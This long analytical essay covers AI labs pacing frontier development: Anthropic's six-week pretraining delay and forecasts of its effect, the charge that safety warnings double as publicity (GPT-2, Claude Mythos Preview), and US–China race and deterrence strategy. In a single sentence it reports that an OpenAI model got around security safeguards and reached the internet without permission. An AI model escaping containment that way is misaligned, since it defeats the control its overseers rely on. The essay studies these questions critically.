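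He proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, to verify the companies' claims. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from their governments where competition law got in the way. Third, the democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states and check that everyone kept them. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and has since begun working with such evaluators.

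Amodei said that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. He thought that an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time for alignment. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reported that leaders of other large AI companies supported the call. In July, more than 1,100 people at frontier companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, had already signed a letter asking the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI.

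The second essay, on 30 November, moved from proposals to actions. Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Amodei wanted the time to improve alignment and to protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. He said no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing the frontier to projects on alignment and related problems. Customers could still use the existing models.

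Anthropic also adopted an experimental rule that, after training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on making later ones more capable. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes this as a small first step towards a speed limit. Amodei wants the law to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days.

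He still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He believes that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that the world would lose great benefits, and that companies can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. That promise resembles the pessimistic scenario of 2023, and it leaves the judgement to a company with a great deal of money at stake.

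### How six weeks became two or three days

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, estimated that the postponed training would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. The group used its computer model of how AI progress speeds up once AI does more of the research, and assumed that one pretraining run started six weeks late while all other research and development continued. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

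The second assumption explains most of the result. Researchers don't stop work when a training run starts late. They keep testing ideas with the best model they already have, and what they learn makes the postponed run better. A simplified calculation, which is not the project's own, shows the effect. Suppose that research proceeds at speed v₀ with the current model and v₁ with the next one, and that the next one arrives t days late. The company loses t(v₁ − v₀) of research, which it later makes up at speed v₁, so the lasting delay is:

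T = t × (1 − v₀/v₁)

Delaying the next model by 42 days sets research back by roughly two and a half days if that model would speed up research by about 6 percent, and by 21 days if it would double the speed. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how useful the postponed model would have been to the people building its successor.

A shorter wait can matter more if the company repeats it. Lifland estimates that repeating a 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. For the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants from the whole industry, Lifland estimates a delay of about two months for AI research and three and a half to five months for white-collar work. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same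 model to estimate the effect on superintelligence and finds that the 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days.

All these numbers fall well short of the year or two that Amodei hoped for. But they come from one model, so their agreement adds little confidence, and Lifland says his medians for the longer wait have very wide ranges around them. The estimate for the six-week delay also measures only lost time. If Anthropic used those weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the benefit could be large even if dangerous capabilities arrived almost on schedule. Moving a hundred people away from capability research might also slow progress, which the estimate leaves out because it considers only a late start to one training run.

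Some readers doubted that the pause was a sacrifice. In the comments on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a reader called Archimedes asked whether Anthropic might have finished one set of pretraining runs and needed its computers for later stages of training. Another reader replied that an insider would expose such a trick. Questions like this are a good reason to want evaluators with enough access to settle them.

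### Evidence that it speeds AI up

Critics say that Anthropic's leaders led early investors and staff to believe the company would not push the frontier and would release only second-best models. Whatever they said in private, that description stopped being accurate in March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and reported that the model beat GPT-4 on most of the common tests. The company has stayed at or near the frontier since. In November 2026, the same month it announced the delay, it released another leading model, Claude Fable 5.2.

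Anthropic's research has also become faster. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, although METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. These estimates don't measure how much Anthropic speeds up others.

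Jacob Coxon, whose resignation in September 2026 made the dispute famous, was 27 and had spent three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), he wrote that OpenAI's staff had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood them well but were "locked in a race". The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure they were under, but did not call it fake.

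That is a more serious criticism of Anthropic than an accusation of bad faith, because the founders expected people who understood the danger to make better decisions. If Coxon is right, such people behave much like everyone else once they have a competitor to beat.

His account deserves some weight. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had left two months before his shares in the company were due to vest, so he no longer had anything to gain from raising its value. This makes him more believable about his own motives, but it isn't evidence of how likely extinction is. Two Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, supported his description, and Benton called it "broadly accurate". According to Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026), their colleague Evan Hubinger added that Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems.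 Lichtenberg also warns against reading much into the post's 100 million views, since a claim can spread mainly because it is already spreading.

Hubinger's remark is hard to reconcile with Amodei's confidence that companies can build AI safely. Both men could be sincere if Amodei means that a plan will emerge in time. But a company that promises to stop when it no longer believes AI can be built safely should be able to explain what it is relying on.

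A public statement of 18 November 2026 called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It criticised Anthropic for warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's February decision to drop its commitments to pause. The Next Web reported that the signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark. The organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

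The list is hard to interpret because it runs from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, who may have signed because they dislike Anthropic's calls for regulation. They could all accept that the company's conduct doesn't match its warnings, but someone can believe that and still think that AI would be more dangerous without Anthropic. Anthropic announced the training delay twelve days after the statement, but the postponed run had been due to start in November, and no public evidence shows that the criticism caused the decision.

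### What each side assumes about rivals

The case for Anthropic holds only if competitors would build dangerous AI about as soon without it, and would do so less carefully. Roger Dearnaley, another reader in the LessWrong discussion, made the argument with illustrative numbers. He said it would be a bad bet for Anthropic to stop alone if things have an 80 percent chance of going well when it leads and only 60 percent when somebody else does.

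His comparison leaves out two effects. Anthropic may make the race more dangerous for everyone, and rivals may copy its safety practices. The test for OpenAI's founding, that the danger d from extra haste must be smaller than q(g − c), already covers the first effect. Here q is Anthropic's chance of winning, and g and c are the risks if a rival or Anthropic wins. If copied practices make a rival's victory safer by e, the test becomes:

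d < q(g − c) + (1 − q)e

With Dearnaley's numbers, g − c is 20 percentage points. If Anthropic has a one in three chance of winning and nobody copies it, the haste must add less than about 7 points. If copying makes a rival's victory 6 points safer, the limit rises to nearly 11 points. But if the other companies are already as careful as Anthropic, only the copying can justify its existence, and the limit falls to 4 points.

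Mowshowitz thinks others copy Anthropic's race to superintelligence along with its race to the top, and he considers its idea of the top "woefully inadequate". In terms of the formula, he believes d is large and both g − c and e are small. Neither he nor Amodei can measure these quantities. Amodei can point to real examples of rivals adopting his practices, and his critics can point to rivals releasing competing models.

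If Anthropic is ahead and its rivals keep going, its six-week delay can postpone the first dangerous model anywhere by no more than its lead over the next company. With a three-week lead, the delay would postpone that model by three weeks at most, and Anthropic would lose first place. Amodei says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. He presents this as proof that six weeks is a substantial sacrifice. It also means that a much longer delay would do little unless other companies joined.

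The AI Futures Project draws a different conclusion from the same short lead. Its forecasters think making superintelligence safe will take many years, longer than any American lead could last, so they want the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate with China in the meantime. If China seemed determined to race regardless, they would have the United States resume, as slowly as it could without losing. They assume a visible American pause would make Chinese leaders more willing to agree. Amodei is more worried that those leaders would use the pause to get ahead. According to CTech, Coxon thinks preventing a global race may eventually require a temporary ban, applied to everyone, on improving models' capabilities.

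A little evidence suggests that OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival, will sometimes slow down while others are still racing. OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September 2026, two months before Anthropic announced its own delay. On the day of Amodei's second essay, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. But OpenAI delayed its training after one of its own models had got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission, so the delay doesn't show that OpenAI would follow a competitor's good example.

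## Warnings as publicity: GPT-2 in 2019 and Claude Mythos in 2026

A company that warns its AI might end the world is also claiming that its AI is extraordinarily powerful. Critics suspect that customers and investors respond more to the claim about power than to the warning. If so, a warning can bring money into AI even when the person giving it wants the laboratories shut down.

Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that repeats a seller's claims about what a technology can do but calls the results bad instead of good. A salesman who says a machine will transform society and a critic who says it will wreck society both tell the public that the machine works. The critic may be more persuasive because he has nothing to sell.

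### Marcus's "own goal"

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has doubted large language models for years, aims this charge at campaigners more than at companies. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he argues that people who insisted AGI was close gave AI companies "essentially free publicity" and helped persuade the White House that language models were critical to the nation's survival. They wanted to slow AI down but, in his view, only sped it up. Marcus also thinks society should work much harder on AI safety, and he fears that after too many false alarms nobody will listen when true AGI arrives.

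He drafted the argument in the summer of 2025 but published it only in March 2026, after reading an essay by Casey Mock about a quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon. By Marcus's account, Amodei had resisted letting the military use Anthropic's AI for mass surveillance or for autonomous drones with no human in control. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, signed a contract with OpenAI instead.

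Mock thought something like this was bound to happen after years of talk about AI as the most consequential technology in history. The blogger BB (2026), in *The unexpected consequences of Doomer propaganda*, quotes Mock's comparison of Hegseth to a six-year-old who has watched McDonald's commercials and is then driven past one of the restaurants. Effective altruists had told Washington that whoever controls AI controls the future, so Hegseth wanted to control it. Mock thinks the effective altruists had expected officials to respond sensibly to careful arguments and had not prepared for impulsiveness or bad faith.

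It is hard to know how much these arguments influenced Hegseth, since a defence department has ordinary reasons to want good software. Mock also merges two messages. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody would control a superintelligence, not even the government that built it, so an official who believed them would not want one. The other message, that AI will give its owner the future, is closer to the case for an American lead over China. But both messages share the premise that AI will become very powerful, and an official can accept that premise and ignore the rest.

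An older version of the charge concerns regulation. In 2023 Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, accused large technology companies of "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" because they did not want to compete with free, open models. TheWrap's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* quotes him alongside Garry Tan, the head of Y Combinator, who thought the campaigners might be helping big companies by accident. Strict rules cost a start-up proportionally more than they cost Google. But if this was the plan, it had produced little in the United States by late 2026. Congress had passed no licensing law, and the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to withdraw its models in June 2026.

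### GPT-2, the model OpenAI held back

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model, GPT-2, but declined to release the full version. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and had learned to predict the next word by training on text from 8 million web pages. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI explained that it was withholding the model because people might use it to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, or mass-produce spam and abusive posts. These dangers were far less severe than extinction. OpenAI published a much smaller version for researchers.

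OpenAI was fairly open about GPT-2's faults. The model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water, and even on popular subjects only about half of its samples were reasonable. OpenAI called its decision to withhold the full model an experiment and admitted that it wasn't sure this was right. It knew that other researchers could build the same thing, and hoped mainly to give them time to discuss what to publish. OpenAI ended the announcement by inviting readers who were excited about language models to apply for jobs.

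Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, described the general reaction to the announcement as amazement and concern. Most academic specialists in language processing were unimpressed, and many complained that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI could only be withholding it to attract media attention. Six months later, MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported that OpenAI had "catapulted itself into the public eye" and that researchers still disagreed about whether withholding the model was a sensible precaution or a stunt.

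OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. Between these releases, outside researchers tested how dangerous the model was. A team at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of 10. The May version scored 6.07, the August version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI took the small last increase as a reason to release the full model. In another Cornell test, 72 percent of one group found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real New York Times articles, although a person had picked the better GPT-2 samples. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda.

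By November OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse". This doesn't prove the warning was wrong, because OpenAI had withheld the full model from the public for nearly all of that time and admitted it could not know of every threat. But the specialists were right that secrecy could not last. By August, more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had reproduced GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version more than five times larger.

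The episode also encouraged some restraint. The company Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington both adopted staged release for their own models.

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, five months after the GPT-2 announcement. Competition with Google explains the investment better than the publicity does, despite the timing. In an internal email that June, later made public in the US government's antitrust case against Google, Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, worried about how far his company had fallen behind Google in training large models. GPT-2 showed that OpenAI could train them, and Microsoft could have learned that from the model's results even if OpenAI had released it on the first day without any warning.

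### Claude Mythos Preview

Dario Amodei was one of the seven people credited with the GPT-2 announcement. Seven years later, his company, Anthropic, held back a model that could do far more damage. *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, announced that Claude Mythos Preview could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. Anthropic expected other developers, some of them perhaps less careful, to reach the same level soon, and wanted defenders to repair their software first.

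Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw that let it crash any machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It found another flaw in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. It also combined several weaknesses in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to take complete control of a machine.

Anthropic gave the model to eleven outside partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It offered them up to $100 million in free use. By 22 May Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. In June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations.

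The launch was also effective marketing. Many of the world's largest software buyers tried the product for free, with a published price for when their credits ran out. Anthropic also argued in the announcement that the danger was another reason for the United States and its allies to keep "a decisive lead in AI technology". It therefore used the warning to argue both for restraint in releasing one model and for a build-up in American AI development.

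Some experts suspected a repeat of 2019. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes one who said the report "smells overhyped" and complained that outsiders could not evaluate the model. Marcus was more cautious. He doubted that Mythos was AGI but pointed out that AI can cause harm without being AGI.

Outsiders soon tested it. Britain's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, found that the model improved on earlier ones, mainly in simulated attacks with many stages. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI compiled all the public evidence it could find. It treated finding a weakness and writing an exploit (the code that takes advantage of the weakness) as separate skills, because an attacker needs both and Anthropic had claimed a leap in both.

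Anthropic was right about exploits. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into a single index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend in AI models since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. Some sceptics' reports that the two models were equally good relied on results from an early version of Mythos Preview or on tests so easy that both models got nearly everything right.

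The evidence about finding weaknesses was more mixed. Among 21 notable organisations, newly recorded serious flaws were 142 percent above their 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. The rise does not prove that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws, because Anthropic had just given defenders up to $100 million worth of computing to search with, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software that several AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that it found problems to any greater degree than the earlier tools.

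Users elsewhere valued Mythos for more ordinary reasons. In Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), a security executive at Cisco, one of the original partners, said it scanned code much faster and helped experienced staff reduce false alarms. Another user said it needed less detailed instructions than older models, which also makes it easier for an unskilled attacker to use.

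Epoch AI concluded that the model's hacking ability was not just "hype". Anthropic probably overstated half of its claim and was right about the other half, a much better record than the specialists of 2019 would have predicted.

### Why advertise a danger?

In testimony recorded by openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger told the ethics committee of Canada's House of Commons that the idea that extinction warnings are a corporate publicity stunt is "demonstrably false". Krueger had worked in the field since before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, and said the concerns go back decades. He conceded that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product, and he thought many of them wanted to get rich. But he believed they were mostly frightened of what they were building and wished somebody would stop the race.

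The history supports him. Even Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, which argues that the AI industry imposed the extinction story on everyone else, mentions Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published a year before OpenAI was founded. But the age of an idea can't show why a company repeats it today. Altman's private emails to Musk in 2015 are more useful evidence of sincerity.

The other common reply is that companies don't advertise their products as lethal. In *Dear AI Companies*, Newport asks readers to imagine Ford publishing a slick report on how its pickup trucks might burst into flames, then saying it must keep making them because less cautious carmakers exist. He calls this habit "doom trolling" and wants AI companies to stop. But his example also supports the companies' defenders, because such a report would ruin Ford.

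The comparison with Ford fits the danger of losing control of AI better than the danger of misuse. A model that ignores its owner and pursues its own goals is defective, much more like a truck that catches fire. A model that can break into any computer is valuable to anyone who needs to test computers for weaknesses, and Anthropic wrote that the same abilities that make AI dangerous in the wrong hands make it "invaluable" for defence. Arms manufacturers, similarly, openly promote how much their weapons can destroy. Warnings about misuse are therefore more likely to double as advertisements than warnings about losing control.

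Holding a model back can also be evidence that a company means what it says, depending on the cost. Suppose that B is the value of the publicity, R is the revenue the company gives up by waiting, and L is the damage it would suffer if criminals used the model. The company gains by waiting if:

B + L > R

For a harmless model L is zero, so a company that is bluffing will wait only if B is larger than R. Waiting is therefore convincing when the lost revenue is clearly greater than any likely benefit from publicity. OpenAI had no product to sell in February 2019, so R was close to zero and withholding GPT-2 proved very little. Anthropic had paying customers in April 2026 and gave up more revenue, but it recovered some by selling access to its partners, and it sold a similar model to the public two months later. Neither company gave up enough revenue to rule out a bluff without independent tests.

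### What doom headlines do to readers

Critics also worry that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI is already causing. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, noticed that Altman, Amodei and Musk called for a slowdown just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. She did not claim to know what they believed, but argued that apocalyptic talk is convenient for them either way.

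Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the worry on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. In three online experiments in 2024, they showed some people five headlines about AI as an existential threat to humanity, with a short text under each. Others saw headlines about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group saw none. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

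The doom headlines did not consistently make people less worried about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read them rated the expected impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference fell just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses, and it disappeared in the third and largest experiment. In every group of that experiment, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

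Another result is more useful to Marcus. People who read the doom headlines rated AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale the effect was weaker and could have been due to chance. This supports the first step of the publicity charge, that warnings make AI seem more powerful, though the effect is small. Hoes and Gilardi also recognised that their question about capability may have mixed an outcome's likelihood with the size of its impact.

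The experiments don't test the later steps. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone may want to buy shares, ban it or avoid news about it. Nobody asked the participants whether they would invest, and few were likely to be making billion-dollar investment decisions. No study measures the effect of such warnings on investment. A better test would give professional investors descriptions of the same AI company with and without a warning of extinction, and compare how much they would pay.

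### Exaggerated warnings and warnings that attract money

Marcus says that the warnings exaggerated what AI could do and that they made AI companies rich. Either complaint could be true without the other, because a warning's accuracy doesn't determine how much money it attracts.

The first complaint is harder to defend now. In his draft from the summer of 2025, Marcus wrote that he was "hard-pressed to find any domain" in which language models truly acted without human help, and noted that a $55 Atari could beat one at chess. Less than a year later, Mythos Preview found flaws in every major operating system and web browser, nearly all of them without human guidance. Marcus was arguing against forecasts of AGI within two or three years, and a model can be brilliant at hacking without being AGI. But he can no longer say that the warnings described a machine with no real power.

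If anything, this makes the second complaint more serious. If the warnings are right and also attract money, they help fund the dangerous technology they describe, whereas money spent on a technology that doesn't work is mostly wasted.

The clearest evidence that warnings about AI have attracted funding comes from the early years, when Jaan Tallinn and Open Philanthropy put money into DeepMind and OpenAI because they feared AI and wanted to influence projects they considered dangerous. Ordinary investors in 2026 had different aims, and the evidence about them is harder to interpret.

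On 14 September, the first day of trading after Amodei's essay on slowing down, the S&P 500 fell 0.48 percent and its technology companies fell 1.67 percent, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026). The chipmaker Nvidia fell more than 3 percent, but Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose. In *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*, Roytburg (2026) argues that they diverged because Nvidia needs others to keep spending enormous sums on AI, while the companies that rose could profit from a slowdown by spending less.

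Nvidia's share price did not rise, although it should have if investors treated every warning as an advertisement. But investors were reacting to a proposal to build AI more slowly as well as to a claim about danger, and it was the proposal that threatened Nvidia's sales. Oil prices, bond yields and an expected rise in interest rates were also pushing the market down that day.

Anthropic's sale of shares is a more direct case. In its October prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential investors, Anthropic warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The risk section ran to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). On 19 November investors bought 980 million shares at $83 each, raising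 $81.3 billion for Anthropic, and the price closed 17 percent higher that day.

DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026) points out that securities law requires a company to tell buyers what could go wrong, so the warning was not a sales technique. It didn't frighten buyers away. Some may have ignored it as legal boilerplate, some may have decided that extinction would make their other investments worthless too, and some may have taken it as a sign of how powerful the product was, but they would have placed the same order for any of these reasons.

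## Situational Awareness and Superintelligence Strategy: risk arguments in the US–China race

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays on superintelligence. He thought superintelligence could go disastrously wrong and concluded that the United States had to build it first. Two years earlier, Belfield had warned people who fear AI catastrophe that they might talk themselves into this position.

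Aschenbrenner's essays and *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, are the AI risk writings that most resemble nuclear strategy. They deal with how one state can outpace, threaten or bargain with another.

### From the danger of superintelligence to an American lead

Aschenbrenner's argument runs roughly like this:

1. Once AI can do AI research, it will improve quickly, so superintelligence could arrive soon after human-level AI.
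2. The first country to have it could overpower all the others.
3. If China's government got there first, it could make dictatorship permanent.
4. Nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligence, and developers will need extra time for this at the most dangerous stage.
5. A country with a rival close behind can't afford that time, but a country with a large lead can.
6. So the United States should build as fast as possible and spend part of its lead on safety.

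Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner's claim that "the free world's very survival is at stake" and notes that he wanted a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy. Shortly afterwards he started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres, and that later managed a reported $1.5 billion or more. He may have believed everything in his *Situational Awareness* essays, but he also stood to gain if people followed their advice.

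MIRI would agree with Aschenbrenner that AI could improve itself quickly and that nobody knows how to align it. MIRI wants a halt because it thinks alignment may take several generations. Aschenbrenner's plan makes sense only if the most urgent work fits into a lead of months or perhaps a couple of years. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how hard alignment is.

The plan can also cost more time than it saves. Suppose that the American build-up brings superintelligence forward by b months, and that the United States later stops for s months to work on safety. Compared with no build-up, the change in the time available for alignment research is:

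s − b

The pause can't last longer than the American lead, and Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If the build-up brings superintelligence forward by 18 months and the United States then pauses for all of a 12-month lead, researchers have six months less than they would have had without the build-up. Aschenbrenner could reply that the last months are more useful because researchers would have models worth studying. He could also say that without the build-up, China might build superintelligence first and not pause at all.

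Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which closely matched competitors are especially dangerous, which gives some support for wanting a large lead. But in the same model, investing in safety can raise the risk by encouraging developers to deploy immature systems sooner.

Aschenbrenner wanted Washington to use its lead to set up an international safety regime. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that this could work politically. The United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking a Chinese attack, and then either intimidate Beijing or overthrow its government without unacceptable losses. The American government would also have to care about alignment, and Rendall and colleagues think the Trump administration has shown little interest in it. An American monopoly on superintelligence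 could also help a would-be dictator at home.

This last objection seems to me the hardest to answer, because a lead only gives a government the option of being careful.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang take the danger as seriously as Aschenbrenner does but think his remedy would provoke an attack. They argue that China would be in danger if the United States lost control of a superintelligence, and at America's mercy if it kept control. Chinese leaders would therefore want to stop an American project before it finished, and American leaders would feel the same about a Chinese one. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction.

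*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a ladder of increasingly severe actions. A country would begin by spying on its rival's developers. It could then use insiders or hackers to quietly spoil a training run, so that the finished model performs poorly. The next steps are open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, then missile strikes on data centres, and finally wider hostilities. Burying a data centre would not solve the problem, because construction could take three to five times as long and the project could cost several hundred billion dollars, and insiders could still sabotage it.

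"Superintelligence Strategy" draws much of its plan from the Cold War. The ABM Treaty kept each side's cities open to attack, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want similar understandings that nobody will fortify data centres. The superpowers put missile silos far from large cities, so they recommend remote sites for data centres. They model inspections on the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed flights over other countries' territory. The comparisons don't entirely fit together, since data centres correspond to cities in the first and to missile silos in the second.

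A more important difference from nuclear deterrence is that sabotage under MAIM is closer to a first strike than to a second strike, in that it happens while the rival's project is unfinished and might stop it. A country that retaliates after a nuclear attack can no longer save itself, which is why Amadae and others thought a rational president might not do it. The chance of stopping the project makes the threat of sabotage easier to believe, but it also makes sabotage more likely.

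Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the prediction into three claims, taking the United States as the leader:

| Claim | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|
| China expects American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless | 70% |
| If so, China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

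Multiplying these probabilities, which are judgements, gives about 25 percent. Even if each claim were 80 percent likely, the chance that all of them hold would be only about 51 percent.

The middle claim is especially doubtful because an AI project can grow a little every month, with no clear moment to act, whereas a nuclear launch is unmistakable. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over what looks like harmless activity. They think a government might take the risk, though, if it could see that the other side's AI was rapidly improving itself.

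Sabotage also works best against poorly protected laboratories. Delaney points out that someone who prefers this standoff to an American race should not want laboratories to reach the highest level of cybersecurity. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends protection strong enough to stop well-financed terrorists but not the best efforts of the most capable states. That level is hard to aim for, and companies have good reasons to exceed it. Amodei said that one purpose of Anthropic's six-week delay was to protect its model weights better.

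### A strategy with both restraint and build-up

Deterrence is only one part of the plan. The others concern terrorists and national strength, and each part restrains some things and builds up others:

| Part | What it restrains | What it builds up |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Any one country's bid for superintelligence | Spying and cyberattacks against AI projects |
| Nonproliferation | Terrorists' and small hostile states' access to chips and dangerous models | Chip tracking and inspections |
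| Competitiveness | AI agents' freedom to act outside the law, and AI decisions to escalate a war | Drones, military AI and domestic chip factories |

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger the moratorium. They also reject a Manhattan Project for superintelligence because satellites could easily find it and China would not ignore it. They would prefer to end with a slow project under international supervision, after a period of growth and better relations.

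*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that governments accept only a tiny risk of losing control of AI, close to the three-in-a-million limit that the physicist Arthur Compton set for the chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere.

So their paper is not a plan to win a race to superintelligence, but a government can buy the drones and chip factories without accepting the limits. Two of the three men had records that encouraged this. Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired a national commission that in 2021 called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI. Wang ran Scale AI, a company with large military contracts. The day after President Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Wang told him in a full-page newspaper advertisement, "America Must Win the AI War."

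### What officials said

In November 2024, five months after Aschenbrenner's essays, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress to fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* describes this as the commission's top recommendation. The timing is consistent with Aschenbrenner having some influence on the commission, but doesn't prove it. The recommendation's wording refers to advantage but omits the danger that made up half of his argument.

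Members of the Trump administration talked in much the same way, citing only advantage in these four statements. In February 2025 Chris Wright, the energy secretary, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" (Gibbons, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, 2026). His department posted that "AI is the next Manhattan Project, and THE UNITED STATES WILL WIN" (quoted in Angry Planet, *Which Way to Armageddon?*). In July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan with "Winning the Race" on its cover (Phenomenal World, *Great Power Antinomies*, 2025). In September 2026, soon after Amodei's first essay on slowing down, Trump said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

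Vice President JD Vance went further and dismissed the danger, saying "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety".

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is a rare example of an official who cited both AI risk and international competition. After Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists to call for cooperation on AI, Bessent wrote that "the real threat to AI safety" was letting any other nation set the global standard. He cited the danger only to argue for American leadership.

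These statements suggest that the belief that AI will be enormously powerful spread to Washington much more easily than the belief that nobody can control it. Politicians may say different things in private, though, and people who worked for President Biden did talk about AGI arriving soon.

### Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon

Anthropic, which fell out with the Pentagon early in 2026 over surveillance and autonomous drones, had strong views about both danger and advantage.

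Amodei was not objecting to military superiority. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he had proposed that democracies develop AI quickly while denying their rivals advanced chips. According to Transformer, he wanted authoritarian countries to choose between becoming liberal democracies and sharing in AI's economic benefits, or facing a superior army equipped with AI.

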